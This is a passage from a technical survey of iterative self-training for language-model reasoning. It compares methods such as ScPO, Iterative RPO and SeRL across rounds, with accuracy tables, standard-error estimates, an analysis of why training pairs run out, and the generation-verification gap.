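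In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B grade its own solutions to logic puzzles instead of using gold labels. The puzzles describe people who each always lie or always tell the truth, and the task is to work out which are which. Qi and colleagues had the model grade each solution several times, and they kept the solutions on which enough grades agreed. Sampled accuracy rose from 31.0% before training to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after rounds one, two and three.

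Even this modest rise is slightly overstated, because Qi and colleagues tried several agreement thresholds in rounds 2 and 3, and these are the best results. With a 60% threshold in every round, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.3%, then fell to 42.5%. A single round with gold labels reached 46.6%. A round with gold labels after one self-graded round reached 53.2%, so the model could still learn more from these puzzles.

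The slowdown also appears when developers fine-tune only on accepted solutions. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports five rounds of training on GSM8K, in which accuracy levelled off at about 86% whether gold labels or majority votes selected the solutions. With gold labels, it stopped rising after the second round. Accuracy reached 91.0% when selection also checked the reasoning, so 86% was not the model's limit on this test.

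### Three rounds of training on votes

Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 Base 8B with ScPO and measured both greedy accuracy and the accuracy of an eight-sample vote after every round. The Iterative RPO experiments lack vote results.

| | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 8 | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.17% | 51.80% or 58.80% | 14.46% | 18.20% |
| Round 1 | 61.03% | 71.49% | 17.36% | 25.70% |
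| Round 2 | 63.91% | 71.11% | 19.72% | 24.58% |
| Round 3 | 64.21% | 70.81% | 19.76% | 24.66% |

The first round improved both scores by a large margin. The second raised greedy accuracy by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 2.4 points on MATH, but majority-vote accuracy fell slightly on both tests. The third changed very little. Prasad and colleagues therefore stopped after two rounds in their main experiments.

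Their paper gives two figures for the untrained model's vote on GSM8K, 51.80% in the main results and 58.80% in an appendix. One is presumably a typo. In the first round, the vote gain either stayed at about 10.5 points or, if the appendix is right, fell to that level from 17.6. The discrepancy doesn't affect the later rounds, in which the gain fell from 10.5 points to 7.2 and then 6.6. On MATH, the vote gain rose from 3.7 points before training to 8.3 after the first round, then fell to 4.9 and stayed there.

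Prasad and colleagues also trained the same model with Iterative RPO, using gold labels, and the vote improved just as little as it did with ScPO. Wrong pseudo-labels can't be the cause in that run, so ScPO's training on its own mistakes may not be why its vote stops improving. The table shows each method's accuracy after round 1 and round 2.

| Training data | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 8 | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote of 8 |
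|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from votes (ScPO) | 61.03 → 63.91 | 71.49 → 71.11 | 17.36 → 19.72 | 25.70 → 24.58 |
| Pairs from gold labels | 61.41 → 64.29 | 72.93 → 72.56 | 18.64 → 20.32 | 26.88 → 26.88 |
| Pairs from gold labels and votes | 63.61 → 66.64 | 74.30 → 74.75 | 19.88 → 20.48 | 27.35 → 26.92 |
| Majority solutions only, no pairs | 53.53 → 56.71 | 63.91 → 62.55 | 16.78 → 16.96 | 22.92 → 20.20 |
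| Pairs from a reward model | 48.67 → 50.11 | 69.98 → 61.25 | 18.06 → 18.08 | 24.20 → 22.64 |

Greedy accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, though by only 0.02 points in one. Majority-vote accuracy fell in eight, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Gold labels gave slightly higher majority-vote accuracy than pseudo-labels, but even with gold labels it did not improve in the second round.

Prasad and colleagues also tracked the vote share of the winning answer, which increased with every round. They therefore raised the vote share a problem needed to enter the training data, from 50% in the first round to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH in the second. After the second round, the winning answer had a larger share of the vote than before but was not correct more often.

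Prasad and colleagues ran ScPO on a third test, ZebraLogic, which has 1,000 logic puzzles about which person lives in which house. Greedy accuracy rose from 11.6% to 17.0% in the first round and 18.1% in the second. All of the second round's improvement came from easy puzzles. Accuracy on hard ones stayed at 2.5%, and the share of correctly filled cells in the solution tables fell from 47.6% to 45.2%. They reported no majority-vote results for this test.

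One experiment tested whether new problems would restart progress by changing the third round of training on GSM8K and MATH. It used the test questions, without their answers, both to form preference pairs and as examples for writing more problems. On GSM8K, greedy accuracy reached 65.35%, compared with 64.21% after an ordinary third round, and majority-vote accuracy hardly changed. On MATH, greedy accuracy rose only to 20.00%, but majority-vote accuracy reached 25.84%, compared with 24.66% after an ordinary third round. This only returned it to its level after round 1. These scores are not directly comparable with the others, because the model had trained on the test questions.

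### How much of the change could be chance

A test contains a limited number of problems, so two equally good models will usually get slightly different scores. The standard error gives the typical size of such chance variation. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ problems, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 1.2 points for a vote that is right on 71% of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, and about 0.6 points for a vote that is right on 25% of the 5,000 MATH problems. The squared standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their squared standard errors. A difference of more than twice its standard error arises by chance only about one time in twenty.

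| Change from round 1 to round 2, Llama-3 | Points | Problems | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScPO, vote on GSM8K | −0.38 | −5 | 1.8 points |
| ScPO, vote on MATH | −1.12 | −56 | 0.9 points |
| ScPO, greedy on GSM8K | +2.88 | +38 | 1.9 points |
| ScPO, greedy on MATH | +2.36 | +118 | 0.8 points |
| Reward model, vote on GSM8K | −8.73 | −115 | 1.8 points |

ScPO's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K falls by only five problems, far too few to distinguish from noise. The decline on MATH is larger, but only 1.3 standard errors. By the same standard, the increase in greedy accuracy is convincing on MATH and only suggestive on GSM8K.

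This calculation is too cautious in one way, because both models answered the same questions. Problems that both models solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fraction $d$ of the problems, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. The MATH decline would exceed two standard errors if $d$ were below about 16%. Prasad and colleagues did not report $d$, and it may well be above 16%, since an eight-sample vote on a hard problem is often close and new samples could change the winner.

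Other results from the same experiments suggest that majority-vote accuracy on MATH stayed about flat with ScPO and with training on gold labels. With gold labels, it was 26.88% after each round. When Prasad and colleagues gave every ScPO pair the same weight, it rose slightly, from 25.34% to 25.58%. But the 8.7-point drop with the reward model is much too large to be chance, as is the 2.7-point drop on MATH after fine-tuning on majority solutions alone.

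None of these estimates covers the randomness in training. A second training run with different random samples would produce a slightly different model, and Prasad and colleagues reported one result per setting. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. Strozzi had Qwen3-4B write short programs that transform text, checked them with an exact interpreter, and trained the model on the correct ones for two rounds. On 200 test tasks, changing which examples the model was given moved its greedy accuracy between 20.0% and 26.5%.

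Strozzi therefore compared the rounds on the same sets of examples. In one training run, the share of tasks that the model solved within eight attempts rose by 6.4 points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. On harder tasks in the same run, it rose by 3.2 points and then 3.9. Over four separate training runs, however, the gains shrank overall.

### Models whose vote kept improving

Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1 Base 8B, a slightly newer version of the same model, and this time majority-vote accuracy kept improving after the first round.

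| Llama-3.1 Base 8B | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 8 | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.14% | 59.59% | 15.70% | 24.62% |
| ScPO, round 1 | 61.64% | 71.95% | 19.38% | 27.74% |
| ScPO, round 2 | 64.22% | 75.13% | 23.20% | 30.10% |
| Gold labels, round 1 | 60.05% | 76.04% | 22.40% | 31.64% |
| Gold labels, round 2 | 65.50% | 79.61% | 22.86% | 32.30% |

In ScPO's second round, majority-vote accuracy rose by 3.2 points on GSM8K (1.9 standard errors) and 2.4 points on MATH (2.6 standard errors). With gold labels, it rose by 3.6 points on GSM8K (2.2 standard errors), while the rise on MATH was small enough that it could be chance. Greedy accuracy on MATH was also an exception to the usual pattern, rising by 3.8 points in ScPO's second round after 3.7 in the first.

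The two starting models had similar greedy accuracy, and Prasad and colleagues used the same method on both. ScPO and Iterative RPO therefore don't always leave majority-vote accuracy flat in round 2. They ran only two rounds on Llama-3.1, so we don't know whether its majority-vote accuracy would have levelled off in a third.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile (*RoiRL*, 2025) found a much larger rise over many rounds. They took 400 problems from MATH-500, sampled ten solutions to each, fine-tuned the model on those that agreed with the majority answer, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds. On the other 100 problems, the accuracy of a ten-sample vote by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 52% to 69%. The untrained model needed 128 samples to reach 68%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ten-sample vote accuracy rose only from 48% to 52%, which on 100 problems could easily be chance.

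These scores compare the untrained model with the best round, which Arzhantsev and colleagues chose by accuracy on the training problems. They do not show how much of the rise came after the first round. Part of the rise may come from better formatting, because an answer counted only if it appeared in a particular notation within 1,024 tokens.

For some models, majority-vote accuracy barely improves even at the start of training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for two passes over the GSM8K training problems, using gold labels and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 84.8% with a 32-sample vote and from 82.6% to 84.2% with a 16-sample vote. Its vote accuracy was already high before training, whereas Llama-3's started at 59% at most.

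### Six rounds of reinforcement learning on votes

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, tracked single-answer accuracy for longer. Their method starts with 500 MATH problems and has the model write new ones during training. The model samples 16 solutions to each problem and earns a reward for those that match the majority answer. A filter removes problems where fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the solutions give the majority answer. One round covers 7,500 problems.

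The table shows greedy accuracy on MATH-500. It includes Fang and colleagues' rerun of Iterative RPO, which used gold labels and stopped after three rounds.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeRL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| SeRL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
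| Iterative RPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.6% | 44.0% | 42.9% | 42.5% | – | – | – |
| Iterative RPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 72.8% | – | – | – |

With Llama, SeRL's gain per round on MATH-500 grew over the first three rounds, from 1.0 point to 1.8 and then 2.2, before progress stopped. This increase could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence against the rule that the first round brings most of the gain. The three gains correspond to 5, 9 and 11 of the test's 500 problems, and an accuracy near 50% on a test of that size has a standard error of 2.2 points.

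On other tests, the same Llama model followed the usual pattern of smaller gains in later rounds. Its accuracy on ASDiv, a set of 2,305 elementary word problems, rose from 84.6% to 87.5% in the first round, 88.9% in the second and 89.0% in the third. On TabMWP, whose problems combine text with tables, it rose from 46.4% to 68.4% and then 72.3%, before falling to 70.6% in the third round. Between rounds 3 and 6, Llama's accuracy improved by no more than about half a point on any of the five mathematics tests, and the results for Qwen were similar.

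Fang and colleagues also measured majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 after each round, using 16 samples per problem, but published the results only as a graph. Vote accuracy did not rise steadily for either model, even in the rounds where Llama's greedy accuracy improved. They concluded that the models' performance ceiling had not moved. SeRL reproduces the finding that vote accuracy stays flat with a different training method, newly written problems and two other models, although a test of 500 problems could miss a rise of a few points.

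Iterative RPO's poor results in this comparison are harder to interpret. Over three rounds, Llama lost 5.1 points on MATH-500 and 7.3 points on a set of college math problems, but gained 3.0 on ASDiv. Fang and colleagues suspected that the likelihood term made the model overfit its preferred solutions. Two differences from the original setup could also matter. They sampled four solutions per problem, where Pang and colleagues had sampled 20 on MATH, and they started from models that already had extensive training in mathematics. Zhong and colleagues, who used ten samples, saw clear gains on GSM8K with models from the same Qwen2.5 family. The original results evidently do not carry over to every model and setting.

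### One more round or eight votes

A developer who wants better answers from a model after its first round can train it for another round or take a vote. Another round uses extra compute once, and each answer then takes about as much compute as before. A vote over eight samples requires generating seven additional solutions for every question.

The figures for ScPO on GSM8K allow a rough comparison. For the second round, Prasad and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of about 6,700 training problems and at least 5,100 new ones, about 95,000 solutions in total. They then trained on 6,500 pairs for ten epochs, processing 130,000 solutions. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so this step takes about as much as generating 390,000 solutions. Including the sampling and a little extra for the reference model, the whole round takes about as much compute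 as generating half a million solutions.

The compute needed to generate half a million solutions would cover eight-sample voting on about 70,000 questions. Below that number, voting takes less compute than a second round. The estimate leaves out writing the new problems and any repeated sampling, and it counts only arithmetic, although hardware usually handles training more efficiently than generation. The true break-even point could easily be twice or half as high.

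After the first round, a second round of training raised accuracy by just over a quarter as much as a vote did. On GSM8K, a vote raised accuracy by 10.5 points over a greedy answer, while a second round raised greedy accuracy by 2.9. On MATH, the figures were 8.3 and 2.4. A developer who planned to use voting anyway would have gained nothing from a second round with Llama-3, but two to three points with Llama-3.1.

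After one round of Iterative RPO, a single greedy answer on GSM8K was more accurate than a 32-sample majority vote by the model before this training. On MATH, the single answer was only about one percentage point less accurate than the vote.

The computation needed for a round varies widely between methods. Pang and colleagues sampled about 225,000 solutions per round on GSM8K using eight V100 processors and trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s. SeRL needs 120,000 solutions per round. Arzhantsev and colleagues used small models and only 400 problems, and each round took 1 hour 49 minutes on a single A100. One pass over the same problems with online reinforcement learning, which updates the model continually as it samples, took 4 hours 44 minutes.

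Voting can also take less computation, because many questions do not need it. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested a simple rule that uses signals from the greedy answer to decide whether to sample more. On small models, the rule used 36% to 79% less computation than always voting and kept an estimated 98% or more of the accuracy, though with wide error margins. A saving of that size would push the break-even point past 100,000 questions. In these experiments, voting also replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the questions.

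## Why useful training pairs run out

Preference training trains a model on the difference between a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. A problem that the model always solves or never solves can't provide such a pair. As the model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, so a fixed set of problems can provide fewer pairs in later rounds.

### How often a problem yields a pair

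Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and we sample $N$ solutions. They are all right with probability $p^N$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of getting at least one of each is therefore

$$P(\text{pair}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

| Chance that one solution is right | Chance of a pair, 8 samples | Chance of a pair, 30 samples | Average number of wrong solutions in 8 |
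|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | over 99% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 57% | 96% | 0.8 |
| 98% | 15% | 45% | 0.16 |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 2% of the time also yields a pair from eight samples only 15% of the time. When $p$ is close to 1, the chance of a pair is roughly $N(1-p)$. Halving the model's error rate then halves the supply of pairs, so developers need twice as many samples to compensate.

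The rarer kind of solution, right or wrong, also limits how many separate pairs a problem can provide. *HS-STaR* (2025), a self-training method that uses estimated difficulty to decide which problems get more samples, makes as many pairs as there are solutions of the rarer kind. Seven right solutions and one wrong one make a single pair.

The number of pairs a training set yields depends on how a model's accuracy is spread across problems, as well as on its average. A model with 60% accuracy yields pairs for nearly every problem if it solves each one 60% of the time, but yields none if it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Real models lie in between. Llama-3 Base 8B started with a greedy accuracy of 41% on GSM8K. If it had a 41% chance of solving each problem, eight samples would yield a pair for 98% of them. When Prasad and colleagues sorted its solutions by gold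 labels, they could use about 4,400 of 6,700 problems, or two thirds.

### How the supply changed from round to round

| Training data with gold labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 on ARC-Challenge, pairs | 20,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| Llama-2 on GSM8K, pairs | 55,000–60,000 | 55,000–60,000 | 55,000–60,000 |
| Llama-2 on MATH, pairs | 75,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Llama-3 on GSM8K, problems used | 4,400 | 5,700 | – |
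| Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and MedQA, average number of pairs | 22,700 | 27,500 | 20,500 |

The shortage is clearest on ARC-Challenge, where Pang and colleagues explain that many questions no longer had any incorrect samples. They formed 20 pairs per question, so 20,000 pairs came from about 1,000 questions and 5,000 pairs from about 250. Greedy accuracy rose by 7.0, 1.4 and 0.5 points over the same three rounds.

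On GSM8K and MATH, the number of pairs stayed about the same, but the gains still shrank. The pairs on GSM8K may have become less varied. If only one of a problem's 30 samples was wrong, that sample appeared in all ten of the problem's pairs. A loss of variety can't explain the slowdown on MATH, where the model still failed on about 80% of the test problems after two rounds and so had plenty of wrong solutions to learn from.

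The Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 experiments had more training data in the second round than in the first, but the second round brought much smaller gains. The formula accounts for the extra data, because the chance of getting a pair is highest when $p$ is one half. A weak model produces more pairs as it starts to solve problems it used to fail, then fewer once it solves them reliably. A shortage of pairs can therefore slow a strong model, but it does not explain why a weak model's gains shrink so early.

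With votes instead of gold labels, the number of original GSM8K problems that Prasad and colleagues could use fell from 5,300 to 1,400, and they added 5,100 problems written by a model. A lack of losing solutions can't be the only cause, because the number also fell from 5,300 to 1,100 when they fine-tuned on majority solutions alone, which requires no losing solutions. They had also raised the vote threshold, which may explain part of the drop.

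### Looking for losers at a higher temperature

To find more losing responses for training pairs, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in later rounds, and Prasad and colleagues raised it from their usual 0.7 to 1.2.

Sampling at a higher temperature can make useful pairs much more common. Suppose a solution has five points where the model can go wrong, and at temperature 1 it picks the wrong token at each of them 5% of the time. At temperature 0.7, that error rate falls to 1.5%, so a whole solution is right 93% of the time and eight samples yield a pair 45% of the time. At 1.2, the error rate rises to 7.9%, so a whole solution is right 66% of the time and eight samples yield a pair 96% of the time.

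The higher temperature also changes which mistakes appear. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 makes the wrong token in this example about five times as likely. A much rarer wrong token, with a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, becomes about 60 times as likely. The extra losers therefore contain more errors that the model would almost never make at its usual temperature, and training against such errors may change few of its greedy answers. Neither group compared losers drawn at different temperatures, so we don't know how much this matters.

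Problems that the model never solves have no correct solution to serve as the winner in a training pair. Where no human-written solution is available, as on ARC-Challenge, these problems drop out of the training data. Zhong and colleagues found that even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed all ten attempts at more than 500 of about 8,300 medical questions. If the set of problems stays fixed, an unsolved problem can enter the training data only when something the model learned from other problems helps the model solve it.

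*DIVE* (2025) tries to get more variety from the same problems by sampling more solutions per question and reusing solutions from all earlier rounds. Pang and colleagues discarded the earlier data each time, though they noted that keeping it might help. Another option is to have the model write new problems.

### More accepted solutions, but smaller gains

Methods that fine-tune only on accepted solutions do not need rejected ones. If each of $N$ samples is accepted with probability $p$, a problem supplies $Np$ accepted solutions on average, so a better model produces more training data. Zhong and colleagues tested two such methods alongside Iterative RPO. STaR took one greedy solution per problem, while ReST-EM took every correct solution among ten samples.

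| | Training examples, rounds 1 to 3 | Gain in average accuracy, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 5,700, 6,100, 6,400 | 1.9, 0.8, −0.2 points |
| ReST-EM | 44,700, 51,000, 53,600 | 4.7, 1.9, 0.7 points |
| Iterative RPO | 22,700, 27,500, 20,500 | 4.0, 1.5, 0.0 points |

The gains shrank even where the amount of data grew. Most of the added solutions come from problems the model already solves often, where accuracy has little room to improve. If the model solves a problem 98% of the time, a round that eliminated all its errors on that problem would raise its accuracy there by only two percentage points.

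Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, model how repeated self-training can speed itself up and then level off. In the basic version, each round samples one solution to each of $n$ questions, keeps the correct ones and fits the language model to them. With unlimited data, one round would remove every wrong solution and make the language model perfect. Since this doesn't happen in practice, they study the error from fitting the model to a limited number of solutions.

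If the current accuracy is $x$, the round keeps about $nx$ solutions. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, accuracy after the round is at least $F(x)$. Leaving out a small correction for chance, this is

$$F(x) \approx 1 - \gamma - \frac{K}{\sqrt{n\,x}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average. $K$ depends on how many different models the training could produce, how certain the guarantee must be, and how unevenly the model's success is spread over the other questions.

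In the formula, higher accuracy leads to more accepted solutions and a smaller error in the next round. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $K/\sqrt{n} = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 30% to 58.5%, 68.8%, 70.9% and 71.2% over four rounds. The gains level off because a round can accept at most $n$ solutions, so some error always remains.

In this example, a round increases the guaranteed accuracy only if the model's starting accuracy is between about 5% and 71%. Below that range, the round produces too few accepted solutions to learn from, and above it, the error from refitting the model can outweigh the benefit. Four times as many questions would widen the range to between 1% and 84%.

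These figures are guaranteed minimums that a real model can exceed, so the levelling off of $F$ does not prove that accuracy must stop there. The theory also assumes that each solution is checked reliably, and it covers fine-tuning on accepted solutions but not training on preference pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested its predictions on several models. The table shows sampled accuracy on easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a large set of machine-generated exercises.

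| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 55.9% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

The strongest model got worse, as the theory allows when a task is too easy. On GSM8K, the smallest Llama fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, which fits the prediction for tasks that are too hard. The theory matches the size of the gains less well, because Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B both gained more in the second round than in the first.

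The number of questions per round strongly affected accuracy. Qwen3-8B started at 27.5% on GSM8K. With 2,400 questions per round, it rose to 30.7% after three rounds. With 600, it fell to 21.6% in the first round and recovered only to 23.5%. At the starting accuracy, 600 questions supply about 165 correct solutions and 2,400 supply about 660. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question instead of one raised the final accuracy from 30.7% to 32.9%. Zhong and colleagues' smaller Qwen2.5 model started much higher, at 84%, so the set-ups clearly differ, perhaps in how much reasoning the models wrote out.

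### When easy problems should come first

Because of this feedback loop, starting with easy problems may help a weak model. The model gets more solutions accepted in the early rounds and may be good enough to learn from hard problems by the time it reaches them. Liu and colleagues compared this ordering with training on the same even mixture of easy and hard problems in every round.

According to their analysis, the ordering gives a better guarantee if the starting model is accurate enough, each round has enough questions, and neighbouring difficulty levels are moderately far apart. If the levels are almost equally hard, the order makes little difference. If they are too far apart, practice on one level does not prepare the model for the next, and the model again has too few correct solutions.

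In tests with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on finding shortest paths through networks, ordering questions by difficulty usually helped most when the model was roughly 15% to 40% more accurate, in relative terms, on the easiest level than on the next. When starting accuracy was between 35% and 55%, ordered training mostly began to outperform unordered training at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

On DeepMind Mathematics, Liu and colleagues varied how strictly the three rounds separated easy, medium and hard problems. In nine of the ten exercise types they reported, Qwen3-8B did best with a partly ordered schedule. On one type of addition and subtraction, this schedule beat the constant mixture by 17.1 points, and a fully ordered one beat it by 10.6. On finding the nearest whole-number root, full ordering lost 6.6 points. Ordering probably matters less in general than it did in these ten types,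 because Liu and colleagues left out those where the difficulty levels barely differed or the schedule changed accuracy by less than one point.

### Too many easy solutions

Even without a planned order, self-training favours easy problems, because the model writes the most correct solutions for them. Zhong and colleagues divided the MedQA questions into four equal groups by how many correct solutions each received, and found that most of the accepted data came from the easier groups. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for five rounds, accuracy rose and then fell with both STaR and ReST-EM. They suspected that the models had overfitted to easy examples.

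One remedy, HSIR, looks for usable reasoning in failed solutions. A program searches each failed solution for a point where it states the correct answer, cuts the text there, and has the model write a final answer. Of the MedQA questions with no correct solution in ten samples, nearly 70% had at least one failed solution that could be cut this way. HSIR also removes correct solutions with very repetitive reasoning.

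With preference pairs, HSIR raised average accuracy on GSM8K and MedQA by 8.4 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Iterative RPO gained almost nothing in its third round, although it used slightly more pairs than HSIR in every round. The gains therefore depend on the mix of problems and the quality of the solutions as well as the number of pairs. In the five-round experiment, HSIR kept improving, though by less each time, while STaR and ReST-EM declined. Zhong and colleagues concluded that self-training still has an upper limit.

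Some of the recovered solutions may be lucky guesses. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the model wavers between options C and D, and the program cuts the text just after it suggests D, which is correct. With four options, hesitant reasoning will often mention the right one. In a one-round test on MedQA, training on the recovered solutions still raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 41.6% with ReST-EM to 44.5%, while removing repetitive solutions alone raised it to 42.7%. On GSM8K, removing repetition helped slightly more.

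### Preferred and rejected solutions become more alike

A pair can also become less useful because its two solutions are too similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered general requests, graded its own answers and trained on those grades. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for the preferred and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) reports a growing correlation between preferred and rejected answers in emotional-support conversations.

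The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model, shows why similarity weakens learning. For one pair it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\Bigl(\nabla \log M_\theta(y^w \mid x) - \nabla \log M_\theta(y^l \mid x)\Bigr)$$

where $\hat r$ is the value inside $\sigma$ in the loss. Updating the reference resets the factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ to one half at the start of each round, so only the difference in the last bracket can fade from round to round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* proves that its size is at most $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers. As the representations converge, the gradient approaches zero, provided that $C$, which depends on the pair, does not grow.

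Plain DPO is also more likely to lower the probability of both solutions when they are similar. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes this to the push against the rejected solution becoming much stronger than the push towards the preferred one. The likelihood term in Iterative RPO and ScPO counteracts this. Because the term depends only on the preferred solution, it also keeps the total gradient from vanishing. When the two solutions are nearly identical, the loss then works much like ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred one.

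These findings apply only partly to mathematics. With gold labels, one solution in each pair has the right answer and the other doesn't, however similar their wording. If two solutions begin with the same text, the gradients for that text cancel, and the training signal comes only from the part where they differ. The gradient is smaller but better targeted, which may be why Yang and colleagues gained accuracy by pairing similar solutions. When a model grades its own answers to general requests, two similar answers may be equally good, and the preference between them may be mostly noise.

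Taking rejected answers from an older model can restore the contrast. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses the initial model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scores lower than the current model's worst. The table shows how this change alone affects Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against a GPT-4 model on general requests.

| Source of rejected answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
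|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Current or initial model | 6.0% | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

The results were almost the same in the first round, and the advantage appeared in the second and third. This is what we would expect if fading contrast had been slowing the later rounds.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its rejected answers from responses that real users complained about, and keeps them fixed while the current model writes new preferred answers. Over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, the score on a test of real user requests rose from 48.7 to 52.5 in the fourth round, then fell to 51.2. Iterative DPO with both answers from the current model did best after its first round and then declined. *DRIFT* also proves that the average gradient stays above a minimum size, but the proof assumes that enough pairs keep a clear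 difference between their two answers, and that difference tends to disappear.

Rejected answers from earlier rounds may help less in mathematics, because a model gains little from training against mistakes it no longer makes. It also gains little from training against rare mistakes found by sampling at a high temperature.

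## Why a model's own judgement stops helping

A shortage of useful pairs can slow self-training regardless of where the labels come from. A model that grades its own solutions has a second limit, because its grades help only if it recognises good solutions more reliably than it writes them, and each round of training reduces that advantage.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this advantage into a number. They start with $J(f)$, the sampled accuracy of a model $f$. A verifier $g$, which can be the same model, grades every solution $y$ to a problem $x$, and a rule converts the grade into a weight. Multiplying each solution's probability by its weight and rescaling gives a new distribution, $f_w$. If accepted solutions have a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, this is the filtered distribution that Singh and colleagues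 described. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy that the reweighting adds:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

Training then has to produce a new model that imitates the reweighted distribution. If the new model's accuracy falls short of $J(f_w)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the round improves accuracy by at least the gap minus that error:

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t, g) - \varepsilon$$

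A model that imitated the reweighted distribution perfectly would gain exactly the gap.

A majority vote also fits this definition. Filtering by vote keeps only the solutions that end in the most frequent answer, so the solutions kept for a problem are either all correct or all incorrect. Their average accuracy over many problems therefore equals the accuracy of the vote. For PaLM-540B, the vote was 17.9 points more accurate than greedy decoding, and Huang and colleagues' single round of training on majority solutions raised greedy accuracy by 17.0 points. If greedy accuracy is used as an estimate of sampled accuracy, the training error was about one point.

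On a single problem, a little algebra turns the gap into

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $u$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the covariance and average run over the model's own solutions. The gap is positive only if right solutions tend to get larger weights than wrong ones. It is zero if the model always writes the same solution or gives every solution the same grade, and negative if the model prefers its wrong solutions.

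### How filtering uses up its own benefit

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem, 60 right and 40 wrong. When it grades them, it accepts 48 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 68 accepted solutions, 70.6% are right, a gap of 10.6 points over the original 60%. If training on the accepted solutions works perfectly, the next model's accuracy on this problem is 70.6%.

The gain from the second round depends on the kind of grading mistakes. If the mistakes are random, so that any right solution has an 80% chance of acceptance and any wrong one has a 50% chance, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong solutions by 1.6. Accuracy would rise to 79.3% after the second round and 86.0% after the third, and eventually approach 100%.

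If the same solution always gets the same grade, the second round adds nothing. The new model produces only the kinds of solution that already passed, including the 20 convincing wrong ones, so the filter has nothing left to remove. The filter multiplies each solution's probability by a weight of 0 or 1, and doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once.

Larger models seem closer to the second case. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models grade each of their solutions 64 times, the larger ones gave nearly the same verdict every time on most solutions. But the grading model also changes from round to round, so the benefit may last more than one round.

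### Two or three rounds at every size

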